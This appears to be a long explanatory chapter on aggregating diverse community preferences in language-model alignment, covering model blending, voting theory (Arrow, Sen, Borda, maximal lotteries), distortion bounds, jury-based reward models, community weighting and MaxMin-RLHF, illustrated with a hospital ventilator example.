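To train the control model, the researchers had the system write answers and scored each one on the three requested traits. Each score was the probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the answer was better than a fixed reference answer. All three scores therefore ranged from 0 to 1, and the control model learned to raise their average. Unlike Collab, MoPE doesn't use a reward model while it answers a user.

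Both teams used the same 50 open-ended requests and eight trait combinations. A judge compared pairs of answers on each of the three requested traits, and the answer that did better overall won. The table shows each method's average win rate, excluding ties. Because the sets of competing methods differ, only the two columns from Jang and colleagues are directly comparable.

| | Jang and colleagues, judged by GPT-4 | Jang and colleagues, judged by people | Zhou and colleagues, judged by GPT-4 |
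|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no traits in prompt | 44.0% | 42.4% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary preference tuning | 43.6% | 46.7% | – |
| Untuned, traits in prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% | 54.5% |
| Training on GPT-4's chosen answers | 53.0% | 52.2% | – |
| Averaged parameters | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| One model trained on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.9% |
| MoPE | – | – | 62.0% |

GPT-4 ranked parameter averaging first in the original test, but the 24 human judges, and GPT-4 in the later test, preferred the single model trained on all eight combinations. Averaging is still a reasonable choice when there are too many combinations to train on, but it doesn't seem to give the best answers.

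MoPE's first place is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper gives each method's win rate against every other method, so the two figures for any pair should add up to 100%, but those for MoPE and the untuned model with traits in its prompt add up to 107.6%. MoPE's average win rate is 62.0% when calculated from its own row but about 59.4% when calculated from the other methods' rows, which would put it behind the single trained model. MoPE and the single trained model are also almost tied when compared directly.

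Learning when to use each specialist seems to help. With equal weights at every token, adding the specialists' probabilities gave an average win rate of 56.5%, and multiplying them gave 54.6%. Training the control model raised the rate to 62.0%. Without the conversion to a common scale, the trained system did worse than equal weighting, at 54.5%.

### Traits that combine and positions that contradict

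An answer can be both concise and friendly, but it can't advise the woman both to stop treatment today and to continue for as long as possible. Jang and colleagues describe their six preferences as conflicting, but each simulated user chooses only one side of each pair, so neither their system nor MoPE blends a trait with its opposite. These preferences conflict only across users, and the tests show that a blend can satisfy each user separately.

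Opposite traits may be easier to blend than opposite moral positions. A reader who wants short answers and one who wants long answers might both tolerate a medium-length one. A model can also balance helpfulness and harmlessness, for example by giving general information with a warning. Some moral disagreements have a middle position too, such as continuing treatment for another week when people disagree about whether to stop it, but others do not.

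Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, define the conflict rate between two preferences as the share of answer pairs on which they favor different answers. Using human ratings, they pair helpfulness with several other qualities and train a separate Llama-2-7B model for each weighting. The results show when one model can improve on both qualities at once, although none of these models is a blend.

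| Quality paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 20% | Two of five |
| Length | 23% | Only the one that most favored helpfulness |
| Brevity | 77% | None |

When two preferences rarely conflicted, one model could serve both, so separate specialists were unnecessary. Brevity came closest to directly opposing the preference it was paired with, and every weighting made the model worse on at least one of the two. The pattern did not hold on a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, where honesty conflicted with helpfulness only 18% of the time but no weighting improved both. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and controlling repetition raised the scores.

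Tsoi and Dönmez also tested parameter averaging on helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged models trained at neighboring weightings of the two goals and compared the result with a model trained at the weighting in between. The averaged model differed from the directly trained one by an average of 1.14 points across the two scores, while the nearest trained model differed by 1.69. In five of ten comparisons, they detected no difference between averaging and direct training. However, the neighboring models already had similar priorities, so averaging them was easier than averaging models with opposing priorities.

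*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) lists parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding as the main ways to avoid a separate training run for each user's priorities. *LLMdoctor* (2026) compares its method with both on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) argues that training on a weighted sum of objectives handles conflicts badly, because a parameter update that improves one objective can harm another. Its examples of conflicting objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, faithfulness and conciseness.

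None of these experiments blended models tuned to opposing moral positions, so good results from blending traits are weak evidence that blending would work for communities' models. A low conflict rate wouldn't be very reassuring either. The two communities in the ventilator example probably agree about most of what makes an answer good, including accuracy, kindness and clear language. They might disagree on only 2% of comparisons, but those could include every question about ending life support.

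Another reason to treat moral positions differently is that a weighted sum assumes enough of one value can make up for the loss of another. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes evidence from moral psychology that people may instead treat some values as vetoes, which no benefit can outweigh. In the ventilator example, the first community gave stopping treatment a reward of −1. If that community's weight falls below a quarter, the blend gives stopping a higher reward than another week of treatment. Someone who believes that a life is not theirs to end would not accept stopping as the right answer under any weights.

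## What voting theory says about selecting and mixing models

Opposed moral positions are hard to blend, but developers often don't need to blend them, because two communities need a joint answer only when one answer has to apply to both. The woman at the bedside is asking about her own father, so a system can give her one community's advice and give the next user the other's. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a group choosing where to eat. If their tastes differ sharply, they can split between two restaurants, so the minority doesn't have to eat somewhere it dislikes.

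Other decisions affect everyone. A forum's moderation system either removes a post or leaves it up. An AI agent that allocates donated kidneys can give each one to only one patient. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues for a decentralized ecosystem of many systems rather than a single AI that represents everyone. Such an ecosystem suits private requests, but it would not settle whether the forum should remove the post.

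Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to propose a default rule for ventilator patients who left no instructions and whose families disagree. The rule could be to continue treatment as long as possible, stop it, or continue for a week and then review the case. The hospital serves both communities, so it needs a single rule.

### Arrow's theorem and the rules it allows

The obvious method is a majority vote between each pair of options, but the results can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the options continue, review, stop. Another third rank them review, stop, continue, and the rest rank them stop, continue, review. Two-thirds then prefer continuing to a review, two-thirds prefer a review to stopping, and two-thirds prefer stopping to continuing, so whichever option the hospital chooses, two-thirds would prefer a particular alternative.

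In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It sets four conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
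4. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four. A similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) infers that no unique voting rule can train an AI on people's feedback while respecting democratic norms. But the theorem does not rule out democratic training. Many rules treat voters equally and meet the first three conditions, and Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual price is giving up the fourth. The practical problem is that these rules can disagree. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

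| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules each elect a different option. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest result (A over B) and elects B.

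Arrow's theorem applies directly to a system in which several reward models rank candidate answers and a rule combines the rankings. It doesn't apply when a router sends each user to one community's model, because nobody needs a collective ranking. It also doesn't apply to mixtures of probabilities or weighted sums of rewards, because both use how strongly each model favors an answer as well as how the model ranks it.

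The first condition matters too. If each person has a favorite answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, majority votes on length cannot form a cycle. Moral positions, however, can't always be ordered on a single scale like length.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Giving each community control of its own model can still lead to these problems, under conditions that the economist Amartya Sen identified in a theorem published in 1970. Sen proved that a rule will sometimes produce a cycle if it works for any combination of preferences, follows any unanimous preference, and lets at least two people each settle at least one choice that is their own business.

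Suppose a religious community and a secular one each control whether their own model discusses assisted dying. The religious community would prefer that neither model discuss it. If one must, it would rather its own model did, because its members would reject the idea anyway. The secular community wants at least one model to discuss it, preferably the religious community's, because that community's members have heard the least about it.

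| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious community | Neither | Only the religious model | Only the secular model |
| Secular community | Only the religious model | Only the secular model | Neither |

Each community controls whether its own model discusses assisted dying. The religious community's choice makes "neither model" beat "only the religious model", and the secular community's choice makes "only the secular model" beat "neither model". As a result, only the secular model discusses assisted dying, but both communities would prefer that only the religious model did.

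*AI Alignment and Social Choice* concludes that democratic training cannot let more than one rater encode private ethical preferences regardless of what others prefer. This is too strong for separate models, because communities that care only about their own model can each have what they want. Conflict arises only when each community also cares about what the other's model tells its users. Communities sometimes do, for example when they believe that the other model's advice will lead to deaths. In that case, leaving each community in control of its own model seems better than following their unanimous preference, because that preference depends on what each wants the other to hear.

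### One disagreement, several methods

Suppose the hospital has a model for each community. Community A's model gives continuing a probability of 0.70, stopping 0.02 and a review 0.28. Community B's gives the same probabilities with continuing and stopping swapped. The linear mixture averages the two, so continuing and stopping get 0.36 each and a review gets 0.28. The geometric mixture with equal weights takes the square root of each product:

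continue: √(0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.118

stop: √(0.02 × 0.70) ≈ 0.118

review: √(0.28 × 0.28) = 0.28

Dividing by their sum gives about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54. The table compares this result with those of other methods. In the voting methods, each community casts one ballot that ranks the options by its model's probabilities, and a random draw breaks ties.

| | Continue | Stop | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to A's model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
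| Route to B's model | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Pick a model by lot | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Linear mixture | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| One model tuned on pooled comparisons | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Vote for first choices only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Borda count | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Protect the less satisfied community | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The linear mixture gives the same probabilities as tossing a coin to choose a community and then asking its model. This is fair over many separate questions, because each community's answers appear in proportion to its share. But if the hospital needs a single binding rule, there is a 72% chance that it adopts a rule to which one community's model gives a probability of only 0.02. The geometric mixture cuts this chance to 46%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that the geometric mixture has the smallest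 average KL divergence to the distributions it combines, which makes it a compromise in a precise sense.

The row for pooled comparisons assumes that people choose between two answers in proportion to their own model's probabilities. A review then beats continuing in 29% of A's comparisons and 93% of B's, or 61% overall. It also beats stopping in 61% overall. The table uses a reference model that favors no option and a penalty strength of 1. A weaker penalty would increase the review's lead, as in the 60/40 example.

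The Borda count ties because rankings leave out how much each community likes its second choice. If A's probabilities were 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 and B's were 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, every ballot would stay the same, but the geometric mixture would give a review a probability of only 0.32, slightly less than either of the other options.

Consultation and switching need a further decision before they can go in the table. A general model that reads both communities' comments could describe all three options, which would help a relative but wouldn't give the hospital a rule. A switching system like Collab would choose based on its target reward. Continuing and stopping would tie for first if that target were the average of the two models' probabilities, but a review would win if it were the average of their log probabilities.

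### What research on opinion pooling adds

Statisticians have long studied linear and geometric mixtures as ways of combining experts' forecasts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that both preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the experts give the same probabilities, the mixture does too. They differ in how they treat a probability of zero. Suppose A's model assigns zero to stopping and 0.72 to continuing. The linear mixture still assigns 0.35 to stopping, while the geometric mixture assigns zero to stopping, 0.30 to continuing and 0.70 to a review.

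*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this veto as an advantage of the geometric mixture, because each member can block outcomes it strongly disfavors. The mixture would suit people who treat some values as vetoes. But the veto also helps whoever uses it, and here it raises the probability of continuing, which B's model almost rules out, from 0.23 to 0.30. A language model can also give a phrase a very low probability because its community rarely uses those words, and in the geometric mixture this would have the same effect as a moral objection.

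Averaging and the geometric mixture also differ when the system has to remove an option. Suppose the hospital cannot offer to continue indefinitely. If the system removes this option from each model and then averages, a review beats stopping by 0.61 to 0.39. If it averages first and then removes the option, stopping wins by 0.56 to 0.44. With the geometric mixture, a review gets 0.70 in either order, which illustrates the stability that *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes. The order could matter in practice because a developer who forbids some answers for every community can filter them out before or after mixing.

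The linear mixture is less sensitive to how the system divides up the options. Continuing and reviewing both keep the ventilator on today. The linear mixture gives them 0.64 in total, and it also gives 0.64 when they are merged into a single option. The geometric mixture gives 0.77 with three options and 0.82 with two.

The geometric mixture can even miss a compromise when the two communities word it differently. Suppose A's model gives "review after a week" a probability of 0.27 and "reassess in seven days" 0.01, while B's does the reverse. The linear mixture still gives the two phrases 0.28 in total. In the geometric mixture, their total falls from 0.54 to 0.31, below continuing and stopping, which get 0.35 each. A review loses even though both communities find it as acceptable as before. Blending models token by token could have the same problem, since it compares exact words.

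According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can be consistent both about new evidence, which includes ruling out an option, and about grouping options, unless it gives one expert all the weight. Not everyone thinks that both kinds of consistency matter. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) imagines a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials help him decide whom to trust about the address, but a linear mixture with fixed weights does not adjust for those answers. Other critics argue that a mixture need not behave like one person's beliefs, because nobody holds it.

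That last objection is stronger for values than for forecasts, because there may be no true answer for the communities to converge on. The choice of mixture then depends on the system's purpose. A linear mixture suits a system meant to reproduce a population's answers, while a geometric mixture suits one meant to find an answer both communities can accept, provided they describe it in similar words.

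### Pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

Tuning a model on anonymous comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that many developers therefore use without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this holds when there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers and the reward model can give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

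Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% have this preference, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons with answers that omit it, however badly the other 20% need the information. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the minority.

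The Borda count ranks answers by their average value if the differences between people are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. But no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the average in every case.

A Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers, and note the classic criticism that it lets bland answers beat distinctive ones. They add that some developers record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair,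 which turns the rule into Copeland's, where each answer is scored by how many pairwise majority votes it wins.

Keeping separate models avoids the problem for private requests. A router could send low-income students to a model tuned on their judgments, which would mention the grant. But a router that learned to maximize ratings pooled from all customers, without knowing who was asking, would apply the Borda count when selecting a model instead of during training, and it would favor the high-income model for the same reason as before.

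Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect mixed data, which could help a developer decide when to split a model. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on data about helpfulness alone, and 77% on data about harmlessness alone. They explained 53% on the combined data, because the reward model had no information about which standard the raters had used.

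### A reward model can overrule everyone

A reward model that has to generalize to new answers may violate unanimity, which the Borda count respects. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that describe each answer by a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum. They assume that each person's preferences also fit some weighted sum of these features, and that training uses everyone's full ranking. They prove that even then, the trained model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. The result covers the Bradley-Terry method and many similar ones.

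The same reward models can also fail to follow the majority. Even when a single ranking matches the majority preference on every pair and the reward model could reproduce it, training sometimes produces a different one.

These failures occur because the same few weights determine the score of every answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that training looks for the best fit across all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit others that count for more. They report that later work extended the unanimity result to more complex reward models. The theorem shows that collecting more comparisons is not enough to prevent this failure, but it doesn't show how often it happens in practice, where complete unanimity is rare.

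Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both standards. Among the answers that some set of weights could rank first without violating a unanimous preference, it puts first the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It then fills each later place in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that reduces both kinds of failure compared with Bradley-Terry training but does not eliminate them.

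Separate models help here to the extent that each community agrees internally. If all members of a community had the same ranking, some set of weights would reproduce that ranking, and training would find those weights. But a religious community whose members disagree about ventilators could still end up with a reward model that contradicts all of them on another question.

### How much collective welfare pooling can lose

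In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad these mistakes can be. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number s that is higher when choices are more consistent. If s is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value the method's model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the average value that was possible.

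Some distortion is unavoidable. Following their proof, suppose a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If s is 5, the first group almost always picks A and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half of all its comparisons. The pooled data therefore make all the answers look equally good, even though A is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08.

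When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. The same limit holds with more comparisons per person for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses every pairwise majority vote. The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4.

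Standard preference tuning can do far worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its reference model. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare each of two answers with a popular third one, which the reference model almost never gives. The reward model therefore learns too little about how the first two compare with each other. The penalty leaves the tuned model to choose between those two, and it can pick the wrong one. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with s. The example needs a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference model gives, and the researchers leave open what happens when the two match. All these figures are worst cases, so typical losses could be much smaller.

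For private requests, separate models do better than any single answer. In the example with answer A, a router that gives each group the answer it prefers has an average value of 0.28, against 0.20 for the best single answer.

When communities must make a shared decision, keeping a separate model for each preserves information that pooling destroys. Suppose one group picks A over B 99% of the time and another picks B 62% of the time. If both groups choose equally consistently, the first cares about ten times as much, and a rule for selecting a model could take that into account. But the same data could also come from two groups that care equally, if one chooses more carefully. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases, so someone still has to decide how to compare one community's gains with another's losses.

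### Voting on candidate answers

Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the collective choice explicit each time the system receives a question. The system would write many candidate answers, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and apply a voting rule to the predictions. A rule that elects several winners could return a short list of typical answers, which would suit Overton pluralism, but the hospital would need a rule that elects only one.

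They advise choosing the rule by the properties that matter for the task. For language models, one such property is independence of clones, which means that adding a near copy of one option should not change whether a different option wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant gets the most first-choice votes. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this could happen often. Clones also badly affect the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near copies, but it requires a measure of how similar two answers are.

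Voting on one question at a time can also produce contradictions. Suppose three communities vote on whether a patient's casual remarks count as instructions, whether this patient's remarks asked doctors to stop treatment, and whether to stop it. The first community answers yes to all three. The second accepts only that casual remarks count as instructions, and the third accepts only that this patient's remarks asked doctors to stop, so both vote against stopping. A majority accepts each reason for stopping treatment, but a majority also votes against stopping it.

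Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each answer a probability of being chosen. If one answer is drawn using these probabilities and another using any other set of probabilities, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the cycle at the start of this discussion, the rule gives continuing, stopping and a review a probability of one-third each. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the rule always picks it. They cite a proof that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

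Nash learning from human feedback tunes a model towards a maximal lottery by having it compete with other versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, about 2.5 in the example above, even with a penalty for straying from the reference model.

Maximal lotteries protect majorities better than minorities. In the hospital example, the communities are equal in size and every pairwise vote is a tie, so any lottery is maximal. If community A had slightly more members, continuing would win every vote and the rule would choose it with certainty, while the linear mixture would barely change.

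*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) tested voting with a jury of reward models. Each juror is a weighted combination of a few shared scoring functions, so adding a juror for another person requires only a few new weights. The jurors rank the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the experiment, the scoring functions represented six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by setting how much they cared about each concern, then estimated their weights from comparisons. The estimated jurors ordered 86–91% of answer pairs as the simulated people would.

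The table shows which numbered answer won most often across 200 randomly drawn juries of 30. The mixed jury had equal numbers of jurors from each century.

| | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed, first-choice vote or instant runoff | Mixed, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

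When all jurors came from the same century, the four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With the mixed jury, they agreed only about witchcraft. On the other two questions, the voting rule determined whether the 16th-century or the 20th-century answer won. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, instant runoff's most frequent winner came first in only 41% of juries.

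Freedman chose the simulated people's values by hand and used only three questions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a real jury's decision would depend on the voting rule. But it shows that a developer who replaces a pooled reward model with a vote still makes an important choice by picking the rule. The advantage of a vote is that others can see that choice, inspect the ballots and recount them under another rule.

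The jury can also change as values do. Freedman proposes recruiting new people regularly and dropping older jurors. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round and the jury covers the last ω rounds, then the error from outdated jurors is at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five rounds and a shift of 0.02 per round, this is 0.04. A shorter window makes the jury more current but also smaller, and a smaller jury represents the population less reliably.

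A jury, like the raters who compare model answers, can choose only from the candidates it is given, so community models could help by writing those candidates. The result would still depend on how many jury seats each community gets.

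## How much weight each community gets

Allocating jury seats, like setting the weights in a mixture, requires deciding how much each community should count. In the hospital example so far, the two communities were the same size. Now suppose that community A, which wants to continue treatment, makes up 70% of the hospital's patients, and community B makes up the other 30%. A's model still gives continuing a probability of 0.70, stopping 0.02 and a review after a week 0.28. B's model still gives continuing 0.02, stopping 0.70 and a review 0.28.

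### Four ways to set the weights

Population weights would give A 0.7 and B 0.3, so that every person counts equally. Equal weights treat communities as equals, as the US Senate treats states. They protect small communities, but they give a member of B more than twice the influence of a member of A.

Developers can also let each user choose the weights. The moral argument for this is that people should decide which traditions guide their own lives. That argument is persuasive in the case of the woman at the bedside, but less so for the hospital, because its default rule binds patients who had no say in the weights.

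Blair and Larson protect the worst-off community in their consensus statements. This approach doesn't need weights, because only the least satisfied community's view of each option counts. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a shared rule should be acceptable to the people it suits least. In the hospital example, the result is a review, whatever the sizes of the two communities.

The table shows what the other three schemes do to the two mixtures.

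| | Linear: continue | Linear: stop | Linear: review | Geometric: continue | Geometric: stop | Geometric: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.496 | 0.224 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Equal weights | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| A user who gives B 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.632 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Moving from equal weights to population weights leaves B worse off in both mixtures. Under population weights, the geometric mixture gives B's favorite option less than half the probability that the linear mixture does. But it also makes a review much more likely and continuing, B's least favorite option, somewhat less likely.

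On a scale where B's worst option is 0 and its best is 1, B does better with the geometric mixture than with the linear one only if it rates a review above about 0.61. For A, on its own scale, the threshold is about 0.39. If both communities rate a review at 0.5, A, the majority, does better with the geometric mixture, and B, the minority, does better with the linear one. The geometric mixture can therefore benefit the larger community at the smaller one's expense, even though it favors compromise.

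### Split, overlapping and missing communities

Under equal weights, a community can gain influence by splitting. If A submits two identical models, each of the three models gets a third of the weight, so A gets two-thirds. The probability of stopping falls from 0.36 to 0.25 in the linear mixture and from 0.23 to 0.12 in the geometric one, even though no one's views have changed. Population weights prevent this because A's two models would together still get 0.7.

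A developer who can't count members could instead adapt the correction for near copies that Halpern and colleagues describe. It weights each answer by how often it is the nearest one to a random point in a space where similar answers are close together. Suppose two answers are at opposite ends of a line, so each has a weight of 0.5. If someone adds a near copy of the first answer, 2% of the way along the line, the two copies get 0.51 between them instead of the two-thirds they would get if all three answers had equal weight. The same approach could work for models, but the developer would have to decide what counts as similar, since two churches may agree about ventilators and disagree about almost everything else.

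Wu and Bodhwani point out that an average of communities weighted by size matches the population only if everyone belongs to exactly one community. Suppose that of 100 patients, 60 are religious, 50 are over 65, 30 are both and 20 are neither. Suppose also that 45 of the religious patients and 35 of the older ones think treatment should continue, including all 30 who are both, and that none of the 20 who are neither agree. Then 50% of the patients think treatment should continue, but weighting the two groups by size gives 73%, because it counts 30 people twice and leaves out 20.

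The developer could fix this by using four separate groups: religious only, older only, both and neither. But ten yes-or-no traits would produce 1,024 groups, most of them too small to survey. The right weights may also depend on the question. For example, the people affected by a rule about ventilators are probably older than the city's population as a whole.

As with Modular Pluralism, no weighting can represent a community that has no model in the pool. Suppose a fifth of the patients belong to a third community, which believes that the family should decide. A and B then make up 56% and 24% of patients. If the developer rescales their shares to sum to one, they become 0.7 and 0.3, and the weights no longer show that a community is missing. If the two models each give "let the family decide" a probability of 0.01, every linear mixture of them does too, and the geometric mixture never raises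 it above about 0.02. Protecting the worst-off community wouldn't help either, because the system would never check how satisfied the third community is.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-off protection to standard preference tuning, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with an impossibility theorem about training one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that picks one answer over another 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. Each group's error is the 80-point difference between the groups multiplied by the share of raters outside that group.

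The theorem extends this to the tuned language model. It compares the reward a group gets from that model with what the group would get from a model tuned only for it:

gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences differ from other groups', and C depends on the penalty strength and some technical constants. Small and distinctive groups therefore lose the most. The exact formula is doubtful, because the proof sketch squares the error in the reward but the final bound doesn't square ε × (1 − η). This detail doesn't affect the conclusion that distinctive minorities do worse.

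MaxMin-RLHF first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then tunes the language model in rounds, each time adjusting it to raise the reward of the group whose average reward is lowest. Everyone still gets the same model, so the method can't fully fit every group's preferences at once, but it can change which group the model fits worst.

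Sorting raters requires more than one choice from each person, as the 60/40 example showed. According to Halpern and colleagues, two choices per person can be enough under mild conditions.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of the training comparisons favored positive movie reviews and 20% favored short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, however, so neither group had to give anything up.

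A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and the three pairs of opposed traits from Jang and colleagues' work on averaging parameters. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers. The table shows how accurately the single reward model predicted each group's choices for the first pair of traits, and how often the tuned model beat the untuned one, averaged over all three pairs.

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
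|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With twice as many majority raters as minority raters, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that pooling ratings can leave a minority's preferences unrepresented. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. It appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it leads by about four points for the second group. With only 50 test prompts, that lead could easily be chance.

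### Does worst-off protection give small groups a veto?

Because worst-off protection ignores numbers, B could shrink to 1% of the hospital's patients and still block the option that the other 99% prefer.

A small group can also gain influence by being extreme. Suppose a faction leaves B and submits a model that gives stopping a probability of 0.98 and each of the other options 0.01. The lowest probability from any community's model is now 0.01 for continuing, 0.01 for a review, and 0.02 for stopping, which comes from A's model. The rule therefore switches to stopping, however small the faction is. Submitting a copy of an existing model has no effect under this rule because the lowest probabilities stay the same, but splitting off the most uncompromising members can change the result.

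One reply is to protect each group in proportion to its size. Blair and Larson do this with a lottery that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of everyone's satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but for one person from each half the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favors the first answer. Unlike a rule that protects the worst-off, Nash welfare also accounts for how many people are on each side.

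If each community's satisfaction with an option is the probability its own model gives that option, the Nash lottery for the hospital assigns a probability of about 0.71 to continuing, 0.29 to stopping and 0 to a review. B's expected satisfaction is 0.216. If B instead took 30% of the lottery and put it all on stopping, it would get only 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 from that share, so it has no reason to break away. Economists say that a lottery is in the core when no group could do better by using its own share separately. Blair and Larson use a proof that maximizing Nash welfare always produces a lottery in the core.

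A review drops out of the lottery because the two communities' satisfaction with it totals only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for each of the other options. Nash welfare selects a compromise only when the communities like it enough. It also removes the veto, since if B had 1% of patients, it would get no share of the lottery. The hospital might still dislike the method, because B would have a 71% chance of living under the rule it likes least. Proportional shares make more sense when there are many decisions to divide between the communities.

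The lottery is also impractical for long answers because the program has to list every statement it might produce. Blair and Larson tested it with three options at each of four steps, which makes 81 possible statements. With 50 steps there would be about 7 × 10²³.
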